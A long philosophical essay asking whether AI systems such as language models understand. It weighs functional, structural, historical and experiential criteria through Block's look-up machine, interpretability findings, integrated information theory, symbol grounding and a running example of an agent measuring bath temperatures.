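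An ability-based account still has to specify the range of cases it covers. LOOK-UP predicts falls of exactly one, two or three seconds better than EQUATION, because its observations include the effect of the air. An engineer could also make LOOK-UP average neighbouring entries. For a heavy object, the entries for 2 and 3 seconds would be close to 19.6 and 44.1 metres, so the program would give 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, about 4% too much. It would then have some of EQUATION's ability and, on an ability-based account, some understanding.

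A system's test performance can overstate or understate what it understands. A law graduate who does well in the bar exam probably also has abilities that the exam doesn't test, but a language model with the same score may not. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an early model, could work out that this person would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to notice that the person could now see the popcorn, which suggests that it had only learned a familiar pattern. But other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see, so the models may have lacked knowledge about transparent bags rather than the ability to reason about beliefs.

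### Which abilities count

The best known of the functional criteria philosophers have proposed is Alan Turing's. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with whether one could pass for a person in a typed conversation. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that Turing meant passing to be sufficient for intelligence, not a definition of it. In a BBC broadcast, Turing said that the two questions weren't the same but were "near enough for our present purposes".

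Turing's test depends on the judge, and people are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block therefore considers a stricter version without a judge, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. A paralysed person who cannot respond still has this capacity, as does a clever person who pretends to be stupid.

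Ludwig Wittgenstein held that we can identify a word's meaning with how people use it. Some philosophers have extended this idea to understanding. In their view, understanding the word "bottle" means being able to use it appropriately in different contexts, which doesn't require any particular representation in the head.

James Woodward's criterion is the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands falling objects can work out that a stone would have fallen about 5.1 metres in 2.5 seconds on the Moon, where g is about 1.62 metres per second squared. EQUATION can give this answer only if users can change g. It also matters to know which changes make no difference, such as doubling the mass of a stone falling in a vacuum.

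Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation and will act rationally on them. Someone playing chess against a computer uses this strategy when she expects it to protect its queen, even if she knows nothing about its program. Dennett held that if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in many situations, the system really has beliefs.

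All these criteria concern what a system does or would do. Causal-role functionalism also concerns its internal states, though only their causes and effects. Hilary Putnam's early version compared the mind to a machine with a table of states. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block illustrates such a table with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents.

| Input | In state S₁ | In state S₂ |
|---|---|---|
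| Nickel (5 cents) | Gives nothing, goes to S₂ | Gives a Coke, goes to S₁ |
| Dime (10 cents) | Gives a Coke, stays in S₁ | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S₁ |

S₂ is whatever state makes the machine behave as if it had already received five cents. It could be the position of a lever or a voltage. Nobody thinks a Coke machine has a mind, but Putnam proposed that a person has a far larger table, and that each mental state is one of the states in it.

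David Lewis instead defined mental states through a whole theory of how they interact. Suppose the theory is that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and that worry makes them wrinkle their brows. One replaces "pain" and "worry" with variables:

x is in pain if and only if there are states P and W such that skin damage causes P, P causes both W and the sound "ouch", W causes brow-wrinkling, and x is in P.

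The definition contains no mental terms, so it isn't circular. Block points out that one could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that met this definition without feeling pain. Lewis would base the definition on all our common-sense beliefs about pain, which would make it much harder to satisfy.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's best-known objection to input-output criteria is a much larger version of LOOK-UP. Programmers with a very large grant write down every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might decide to reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B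 and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for the whole hour. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster":

1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has this capacity.
3. The machine isn't intelligent.
4. So intelligence isn't this capacity.

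The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Block supports it with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so his brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant himself. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first. But if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, it could produce puns that had never occurred to them.

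Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies don't count as intelligent. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who wrote good articles and made good films, just because they processed information differently from people.

The machine is a counterexample to Turing's test if one treats the test as a definition. It is also a problem for the other behavioural criteria, because it uses "bottle" correctly, answers every typed question about what would have happened if things had been different, and can be predicted as well as a real Aunt Bertha by someone who assumes it has her beliefs. Block extends the argument to robots, which answers the objection that understanding involves actions as well as words. He argues that a robot's senses could distinguish only a finite number of inputs, so programmers could in principle list a sensible action for every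 possible sequence of them.

Causal-role functionalists can agree with Block about the machine. In McDermott's example, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A person who hears this forms a single belief that can affect what she says at any later point. The machine has separate entries for every way the conversation might continue, and no obvious state that plays the role of that belief.

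### Does it matter that the table is impossible?

Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are too many possible conversations. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. McDermott limits the judge to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of common words, and still finds about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ things the judge could type at each turn. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

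In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber used physics to calculate how much information space and time can hold and transmit. He explains in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) that, within these limits, a machine relying on memorized conversations could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, then nothing unintelligent could have that capacity, even in a universe with different physics. This is a good reply to someone who is defining intelligence, but the test can still be evidence of intelligence, which may be all that Turing wanted. In the actual universe, anything that keeps up a sensible conversation for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

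The same goes for language models, since a model with a trillion adjustable numbers cannot store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that training produces an approximation to the probabilities of what comes next in a text, not "a table of canned completions". Models can still repeat passages they have memorized, so this doesn't show that any particular answer is original.

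The argument from size also works only for open-ended tests. Suppose an instrument calculates a temperature from a voltage between 0 and 9.999 millivolts, in steps of 0.001, and a room temperature between 0 and 40 °C, in whole degrees. There are 10,000 × 41 = 410,000 possible inputs, and a phone could easily store a table with the correct answer for each one. If the only test of an AI system is whether it gets these answers right, passing is no evidence that it does more than look them up.

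McDermott replies that the table might be intelligent after all. If cognitive scientists eventually wrote a program that models a human mind, engineers could apply automatic rules that gradually replace its calculations with stored results until only a table is left. McDermott thinks that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program should also attribute them to the table, because the table is the same program in an optimized form.

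This is plausible for small changes. A person who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56, instead of working it out, hasn't stopped understanding multiplication. The claim is less convincing when nothing is left to work out. If the original program had any thoughts about Pradeep, it seems more natural to say they occurred while the engineers calculated the entries, and that the table only stores the results. But McDermott does show that Block can't rely on the programmers having thought of every reply, since a table could be produced without anyone imagining the conversations in it.

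One could also try to exclude the table by defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without exponentially growing memory or search. Block replies that this concedes his main point, that behaviour alone is not enough to judge intelligence, because the condition concerns how the system produces its replies. He also calls the condition ad hoc and doubts that it would work. If the growth only has to stay manageable for the length of a test, some version of his machine might still count as intelligent. If no such growth is allowed at all, people might not count, since their brains may also only postpone it.

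### A nation that carries out a mind

Block has a separate thought experiment for causal-role functionalism. He imagines an artificial body that looks human but has no brain. Radios connect it to a billion people in China, and satellites display a letter that everyone can see. Each person carries out one small part of the table of states that describes a particular human mind. For example, when the letter is G and input light 17 comes on, one citizen presses output button 191 and changes the letter to M. (Later retellings often have each citizen play the part of a neuron.) For an hour, the system has the same pattern of inputs, outputs and internal states as the person it imitates. It would also have responded to other inputs as that person would, so it isn't just replaying a recording.

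If mental states are only causal roles, the system must have every mental state whose role it fills, including pain. Block finds this hard to believe. Requiring the right internal organisation rules out his table but not the nation, which already has that organisation.

Like Searle's room, the system would be very slow, but Block doesn't think this matters. Putnam had tried to rule out such cases by stipulating that a creature that feels pain can't be made of parts that have the same kind of organisation. Block objects with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. If a traveller ate food made of these ships until they had replaced most of her body, she would presumably still feel pain.

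A billion people may also be far too few. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that an adequate table would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so it is unclear why anyone should trust an intuition about it. The number is so large because the table treats each total condition of the mind as a separate state. If each person played one neuron instead, about 86 billion people would be enough, which is about ten times the world's population but at least imaginable.

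The remaining disagreement is about whether to trust the intuition. Block acknowledges that a lump of grey matter doesn't seem likely to have feelings either. He answers that we know brains can have feelings because we have brains and feelings, but we have no such evidence about nations. He adds that the system screams and winces because its designers wanted it to imitate a person, so we can explain this behavior without supposing that it feels pain. These are good reasons not to be confident that the nation feels anything, but they don't show that it doesn't. Dennett was willing to accept that such a system would have a mind.

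Block's nation example is also a weaker objection to functionalism about understanding than to functionalism about pain. Block mainly doubts whether the nation has experiences. If understanding doesn't require experience, one could hold that the nation understands a question about hamburgers without feeling anything. The nation has something that works like a belief about hamburgers, which Block's look-up machine lacks.

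### An AI that understands its measurements

Suppose an AI agent has to measure temperatures in an unfamiliar building. It has to choose what to measure and how. If the question is whether a metal tap will burn someone, the temperature of the water won't be enough. It also has to correct its measurement model when conditions change, for instance by raising the assumed temperature of a thermocouple's reference junction from 25 °C to 40 °C when it finds that the junction is in a boiler room. And it has to defend the result. If an engineer looks up 3.10 millivolts and insists that the bath is at 76 °C, the agent should be able to explain why the bath is at 100 °C, and to change its mind if the engineer has a better argument.

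Woodward's questions can test whether the agent can do more than repeat an explanation. One could ask what the voltmeter would show if the far ends of the wires were in the bath too. The answer is zero, however hot the water is, because both ends would be at the same temperature. One could then put those ends in the bath and see whether the agent notices that its readings have become useless.

On an ability-based account, an agent that can do all this in a wide enough range of new conditions understands its measurements, and understanding requires nothing more. On this view, the agent's report doesn't depend on people for its meaning. Causal-role functionalists would also look at how the agent uses the result. If it has a state that works like a belief about the water, the same reading of 40 °C should lead it to give different advice for an adult and for a baby.

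Someone who still thinks something is missing has to name an ability the agent lacks or explain why abilities aren't enough. Block's machine is a reason to doubt that abilities are enough by definition. It is a much weaker reason to doubt this agent, because no table could hold a reply to every fault, building and objection the agent might meet.

Functional criteria are especially attractive for a measuring system because people mostly want it to work. Chen and colleagues note that performance may be what matters most when an AI system is a tool. Functional criteria also don't commit anyone to treating the system as a person. Lin recommends describing what models can do in functional terms and distinguishing competence at a task from agency, which involves states such as beliefs and desires. A causal-role functionalist might object that some beliefs come with the competence, but could agree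 that moral standing is a separate question.

It is hard to say how wide a range of conditions a system must handle to count as understanding, and it is equally hard for a person. By these criteria, a technician who can use the standard table but does not know why the room's temperature matters understands the measurement less well than an agent that can explain why it matters and act on the explanation.

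## Structural criteria: judging by how a system is organised

Some people who judge understanding by structure look at a system's representations, and others look at its physical make-up. Someone can accept either approach without accepting the other.

### What makes a state a representation

Suppose an AI agent measures the temperature of baths with a thermocouple, and researchers find a number, h, inside its network that rises as the water gets hotter. If understanding depends on representations, it matters whether h represents the water's temperature or merely rises and falls with it.

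A representation should at least correspond to what it represents, meaning that relations among internal states match relations among things in the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. According to some models of navigation, the rat uses this map to plan a short route before it moves.

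But correspondence is too easy to find. If we pair 101 grains of sand in any way with the whole-degree temperatures from 0 to 100 °C, and call one grain "higher" than another when it is paired with a higher temperature, the order of the grains matches the order of the temperatures exactly. Anything with enough parts can be mapped onto any structure in this way, so if correspondence were sufficient for representation, a bucket of sand would represent both temperature and the Paris metro. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for Bertrand Russell's theory of perception in 1928.

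Specificity is a further condition. In a room at 25 °C, hotter water always produces a higher voltage, so h could be tracking the water's temperature or the voltage. The same bath produces a lower voltage in the hotter boiler room, so if h drops when the agent moves there, it was tracking the voltage. Researchers at Anthropic made a similar check on a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. The pattern was most active only for that bridge, so it wasn't simply a response to bridges or landmarks.

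Williams has a related worry about models trained only on text. If a model's internal states for colour words mirror the similarities among colours, this may be a side effect of how people use the words. He suggests a test using countries and their capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to fit either the real capitals or the cities that writers most often mention with each country, such as Sydney with Australia. If one adjustment improves the model's performance more than the other, that is evidence that the model relies on the corresponding structure.

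The system must also use the state. In an example Williams takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some pattern in the environment. The shades represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. To test whether the agent uses h, researchers could set h to its usual value for 40 °C while the water is at 100 °C, and see whether the agent invites someone to get in. When the Anthropic researchers forced the bridge pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

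Finally, a representation must be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a state in a frog's brain that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If the state represents whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by saying that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and they trace that function to evolution, learning or design. Suppose the thermocouple falls out of the bath and h drops to its value for 22 °C. This is an error if h's function is to track the water, but not if its function is only to track the voltage.

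A system's function can be hard to identify. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" has made a mistake if its task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to predict what people will write. He thinks the model's training determines which task it has.

### How much function comes back in

The condition about use makes the criterion partly functional, as Chen and colleagues suspect. How functional it is depends on what counts as use. Williams requires that the system's success depend on how well its internal states match the world. Distances among states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and the brain might even respond to the distances among its own states. But the match wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies, so the states wouldn't represent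 asteroids.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the requirement that behaviour be successful. On his account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in conditions, even if it is consistently wrong. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with north and south swapped will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. The map also carries information about the ink its printer had available, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does depends on that information.

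Yetman's condition requires a causal role, while Williams's also requires something close to an ability. On either account, correct answers aren't enough, because a stored table of correct temperatures could match the agent's reports without having any state that works as h does.

### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) develop the representational view into a three-tier scheme. They assume that understanding means grasping connections, and each tier involves a different kind of connection.

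The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, the ability to connect different appearances of the same thing. A model has it if "100 °C", "212 °F" and a photograph of a boiling pan all activate a shared internal feature. Beckmann and Queloz treat the activity in one layer of a network as a point in a space with one dimension per artificial neuron, and a feature as a direction in that space. A layer can hold far more features than it has neurons, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

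State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, become fixed during training. Others change while the model runs. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and keeps an internal record of where the discs are. An agent would do something similar if it tracked how a bath was cooling between temperature readings.

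Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a loop of 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. On this loop, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get almost all of the new ones right.

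Inside, the network had come to treat numbers as rotations of a circle. To add a and b, it combines their angles, and then it gives every possible answer c a score

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is how many times faster than the slowest circle this one turns. The right answer always scores 1. On a slow circle its neighbours score almost as well, and on a fast circle some distant numbers do. Adding the scores from several circles solves this problem, as the figures for two circles show.

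| Candidate for 55 + 71 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.935 | 0.063 |
| 65 | −0.969 | 0.998 | 0.030 |

With only these two circles, 22 would still come fairly close, with a total of 1.87. The network used five.

This is good evidence that a network can replace a list of cases with a method that covers all of them. It is less clear that having such a method amounts to understanding. A pocket calculator also contains a general method for addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. The network found its method while engineers built in the calculator's, but that is a difference in origin rather than structure. The calculator arguably also lacks the lower tiers, since it connects "7" to nothing else, but the small network lacks most of those connections too.

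Beckmann and Queloz caution that large models are a "motley mix" of mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is about 92 while others work out the last digit, and together they give 95. Memorized answers and crude shortcuts operate alongside better methods and sometimes override them. So finding a good method inside a model doesn't show that the method produced a particular answer. The bath agent might have an internal state that tracks the water perfectly and still answer with a guess based on typical baths.

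### The brain's causal powers

A program could meet all the criteria so far on any hardware. For Searle, they therefore leave out the causal powers by which brains produce understanding. He compared understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemistry, and noted that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

The comparison assumes that understanding is more like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, than like arithmetic, which a simulated calculator really does. Measurement seems closer to arithmetic, since a program that replaces a thermometer's circuits and receives the same signal from the water still measures the water's temperature. Searle also never identified the causal powers that understanding requires, so his view gives no way to check whether a chip has them.

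Millière and Buckner report a more specific argument from biological naturalists, that evolution has tied the brain's information processing so closely to metabolism and self-maintenance that silicon may be unable to reproduce that processing. This argument concerns consciousness, and applying it to understanding would require a further argument.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised, gives an exact structural test. It starts from assumptions about experience, such as that it is unified, and derives from them a measure of how much more information a system generates as a whole than its parts generate separately.

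A purely feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input towards output, scores zero. As Tononi and Christof Koch explain in *Consciousness* (2014), outside causes fix the state of the first layer, and the last layer affects nothing else in the network. The network as a whole therefore neither determines its own past nor affects its own future. The score is zero whatever the network computes and however well it does so.

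The theory is about consciousness, so it implies that a feedforward network understands nothing only if we also assume that understanding requires consciousness. Someone who rejects this assumption can accept the whole theory and still think that an unconscious network understands temperature.

### Is a language model feedforward?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. This step is feedforward, meaning that no layer sends anything back to an earlier one. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the stack again. If the agent has written "3.100 + 1.000 = 4.100", the total is part of its next input, and it can go on to find the matching temperature.

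The model also reuses results from earlier tokens, but as Beckmann and Queloz note, each layer can draw only on results from the same depth in the stack. Only the chosen token carries information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, while the last layer holds thousands of numbers.

Millière and Buckner report that by writing out intermediate steps, models can use even this narrow loop to solve problems that no single pass through their layers could solve. They also report broad consensus that current models lack the feedback that leading theories of consciousness require. Integrated information theory applies to the physical hardware, so a loop in the program doesn't count. Tononi and Koch hold that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it ran a faithful simulation of a human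 brain.

### Replacing neurons with chips

In 1995 David Chalmers used gradual replacement to argue that physical make-up doesn't matter to consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, organised in exactly the same way, would have no experiences.
2. Surgeons could turn the brain into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job.
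3. The person's experience would then either vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually.
4. It is implausible that all experience could depend on one neuron.
5. If experience faded, there would be a stage at which the person saw only a dull pink but sincerely insisted on seeing bright red, with nothing wrong with their reasoning.
6. That is implausible too, so the copy probably has the same experiences as the original.

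Searle had already described such a case from the patient's point of view. The patient realizes that he is going blind, but hears his own voice, which he can't control, calmly describing the red object in front of him. Chalmers answered that the patient's alarm would be a new thought, and that a brain whose parts all work as before could not produce one. This answer is strong if thoughts depend only on organisation, which Searle would deny.

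Defenders of integrated information theory can reply that whether experience fades depends on how the chips work. If each chip physically affects its neighbours just as the old neuron did, the integrated information could stay the same, and the theory would be consistent with Chalmers's conclusion. If one central processor gradually took over and calculated what all the neurons would have done, the integrated information would fall, and defenders would have to accept that the patient's experience fades without the patient ever mentioning it.

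Even if the argument works, it supports only systems with the fine-grained organisation of a brain. A language model isn't a copy of anyone's brain, so the argument gives it little support.

### Unfolding a loop

Adrien Doerig and colleagues published a different objection in 2019, the unfolding argument. It relies on the mathematical fact that a feedforward network can match any recurrent network (one with feedback loops) over a limited time.

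*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a small example. Four units each hold +1 or −1. At every step, each unit takes on the product of the other three, with some chance of getting the wrong sign. Let the starting values be s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. After two steps without errors, unit 1 holds

(s₁s₃s₄)(s₁s₂s₄)(s₁s₂s₃) = s₁³s₂²s₃²s₄² = s₁

because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. The network is a roundabout way of remembering one value for two steps, and at the error rates in the example it gets this value right 57.8% of the time. A simple chain in which each unit copies the one before, correctly 69.7% of the time, does exactly as well. Two copies in a row preserve the value if both are right or both are wrong, and 0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578. From this input and output, nobody could tell which network was which. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the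 chain has none.

A larger recurrent network can be converted into a feedforward one by using a separate layer of units for each time step. A recurrent network of n units running for T steps becomes a feedforward network of n(T + 1) units, so four units running for 100 steps become 404.

Doerig and colleagues' objection is about evidence, because scientists test theories of consciousness against what people say and do. An unfolded brain would say and do the same things as the original, but integrated information theory counts only the original as conscious. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that the process that supposedly generates consciousness then needn't go with any particular behaviour, so scientists can't test the theory's predictions directly. Tononi and Koch had already accepted that a feedforward copy of a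 person could pass the Turing test without being conscious, but they didn't regard this as a problem.

One possible reply is that feedback lets a system do more with fewer parts, which would explain why evolution might favour conscious brains. Hanson and Walker weakened this reply in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019). They considered feedforward systems with the same number of states as their recurrent counterparts, so both need the same amount of memory and perform the same computation. In such a pair, integrated information can't be measuring efficiency.

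*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* replies that unfolding preserves only a system's inputs and outputs, not the mechanism inside. This is correct, so a structuralist can consistently treat the two systems differently, but it doesn't explain how anyone could find out that the structuralist is right. Some defenders appeal to first-person experience, but other scientists can use one person's experience as evidence only through reports, which unfolding leaves unchanged.

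Erik Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) treats the problem as one side of a dilemma. A theory that depends on inner structure faces the objection that one could substitute a system with the same behaviour but a different structure. A theory that depends only on behaviour avoids this objection but becomes trivial, because its predictions can never conflict with the behaviour used to test them. The dilemma therefore also raises difficulties for some functionalists.

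The unfolding argument is less damaging to structural criteria for understanding than to structural criteria for consciousness. If understanding consists in having and using certain representations, researchers can look for those representations and change them without relying on the system's reports about itself. The argument remains a problem only if understanding also requires consciousness.

### When the criteria disagree

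An instrument that looks up its answers in the table of 410,000 temperatures passes any functional test that stays within that table. On a representational criterion, however, it doesn't understand temperature at all. Even if the entries are in order of temperature, so that their positions in memory correspond to how hot the water is, the instrument reads only the entry it needs and never uses the order. If someone corrupts the entry for 3.100 millivolts at 25 °C, the answer for 3.101 millivolts stays the same.

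A network with one wrong sign is nearly the opposite case. It has internal states for the thermocouple's voltage and the room's temperature and combines them by a rule, but it subtracts the room correction instead of adding it. For 3.100 millivolts in a room at 25 °C, it gets 2.100 millivolts and reports about 52 °C instead of 100 °C. It is wrong in every room that isn't at 0 °C, so it fails any sensible functional test. Yetman could still say that it represents the voltage and the room's temperature, as the misread map represents Toronto. Williams would probably disagree about the room's temperature, because tracking it accurately makes the network's answers worse. If the network wrongly took the room to be at 0 °C, it would report 76 °C, which is closer to the truth.

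An engineer who needs a thermometer today should choose the table, but one who can inspect and modify both systems might prefer the network, because changing a single sign would make it work at voltages and room temperatures the table doesn't cover.

Integrated information theory can distinguish between systems that functionalists would treat alike, even functionalists who compare internal states as well as outputs. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small devices that could each run a tollbooth, opening the gate after eight valid coins. They give the same outputs and go through the same sequence of overall states, but the theory assigns them different amounts of structured information because their parts affect one another in different ways. A feedforward device with enough layers to handle a day's traffic could replace any of them for that day, and the theory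 would give it a score of zero.

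## Two further demands: the right history and conscious experience

Suppose an AI agent gives good advice about baths in every test and has an internal state that tracks the temperature of the water. It meets both the functional and structural criteria. Someone could still deny that it understands temperature, either because of where its abilities came from or because it has never felt anything hot.

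Chen and colleagues illustrate the demand for history with a program that labels certain pictures "class 949". The label is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who sorted them had strawberries in mind. Someone who saw only the number 949 could not guess that it was about strawberries.

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a computer's symbols could have meaning for the computer itself, not only for the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where looking up characters only leads to more characters.

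A four-word dictionary might define "hot" as "not cold", "cold" as "not hot", "warm" as "slightly hot" and "scalding" as "extremely hot". A learner who knows only "not", "slightly" and "extremely" can't learn any of the four words from it. But if someone teaches her "hot" by holding her hand near a stove, she can work out the other three. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) demonstrates this for dictionaries in general. Nobody can learn a whole dictionary from its definitions alone, because some of them are circular, but someone who learns certain words in another way can learn the rest from definitions. So even if meaning requires contact with the world, not every word needs that contact directly.

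Harnad's solution was to connect the names of basic categories to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this links one representation to another and doesn't explain how either is about anything outside the system. Inside a network, a camera image of a bath is also just numbers. They argue that the problem concerns only "referential grounding", the link between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that this is the problem but thinks they haven't solved it.

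Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English-speaking castaways live on neighbouring desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It doesn't seem to mean anything by its replies, even if the castaways find them sensible.

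Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail at questions about unfamiliar objects, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in Coelho Mollo and Millière's version the castaways might never notice the switch. The octopus then has the ability Bender and Koller expected it to lack, and the case against it rests on its lack of contact with coconuts. But it does have some contact with the things the castaways discuss. If they telegraph each other whenever a storm approaches, their signals carry information about storms, as smoke carries information about fire.

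### Twin Earth and twin baths

In 1975, Hilary Putnam gave a different reason to care about history. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs and mental images when they said "water". Putnam held that they were still talking about different liquids, because each had learned the word in a community that used it for the local liquid. If he is right, what is in a speaker's head doesn't settle what her words refer to.

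Something similar is true of measurements. Suppose two hotels have identical baths, each with an identical AI agent and thermocouple, and both agents write "The bath is at 40 °C." Each report is about the bath that contains that agent's sensor, even if the two agents are internally identical. Chen and colleagues give a similar example of an AI therapist that has treated a patient called Alex. Sessions with another patient, Alex B., would have left it in the same internal state, but it has never met her. They suggest some people may be tempted to say it understands Alex but not Alex B.

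These cases are good evidence that history helps determine what a state is about, but weaker evidence that history affects how well anyone understands it. The two speakers in 1750 seem to understand their own liquids equally well. If the hotels swapped their agents overnight, neither agent would need to learn anything about temperature.

### What a state is for

On selection-based theories of meaning, a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping is what helped earlier animals survive. In the same way, the function of certain visual neurons is to detect edges.

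In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that challenges these theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and by pure chance produces an exact copy of a living person. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks as the original would, but none of his states has been selected for anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that theories based solely on evolutionary history cannot easily explain how Swampman could represent anything.

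Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that requiring the right history has a strange consequence for machines. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting numbers happen to match those of a fully trained one. In their view, its states represent nothing, because without a history there is no objective basis for counting some of its outputs as correct and others as mistakes. Even brief training would begin to change this.

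It is hard to believe that this model would begin to understand baths only after training that hardly changed its numbers. But Coelho Mollo and Millière are writing about meaning, and they leave open whether any language model understands anything. Someone could accept their view of what the model's states represent and still judge understanding by ability. By that standard, the lucky model understands baths as well as its trained twin does.

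### Borrowed words

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models are in a similar position. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's causal theory, a name refers to a person because a chain of speakers leads back to someone giving that person the name. A child who thinks Napoleon was a Roman emperor is therefore still referring to Napoleon, despite being wrong about him. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this theory to language models, whose words could refer to things if the models belong to a community of speakers connected to those things by such chains.

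Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who names her cat Napoleon has no such intention and starts a new chain. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models lack the intentions that meaning requires, and that if a model intended anything, it would be to predict the next token. In reply, Steffen Koch suggests that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build it to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name. Neither reply obviously covers new names, as when a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names one of its parts. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that explaining such cases may require attributing intentions to the model.

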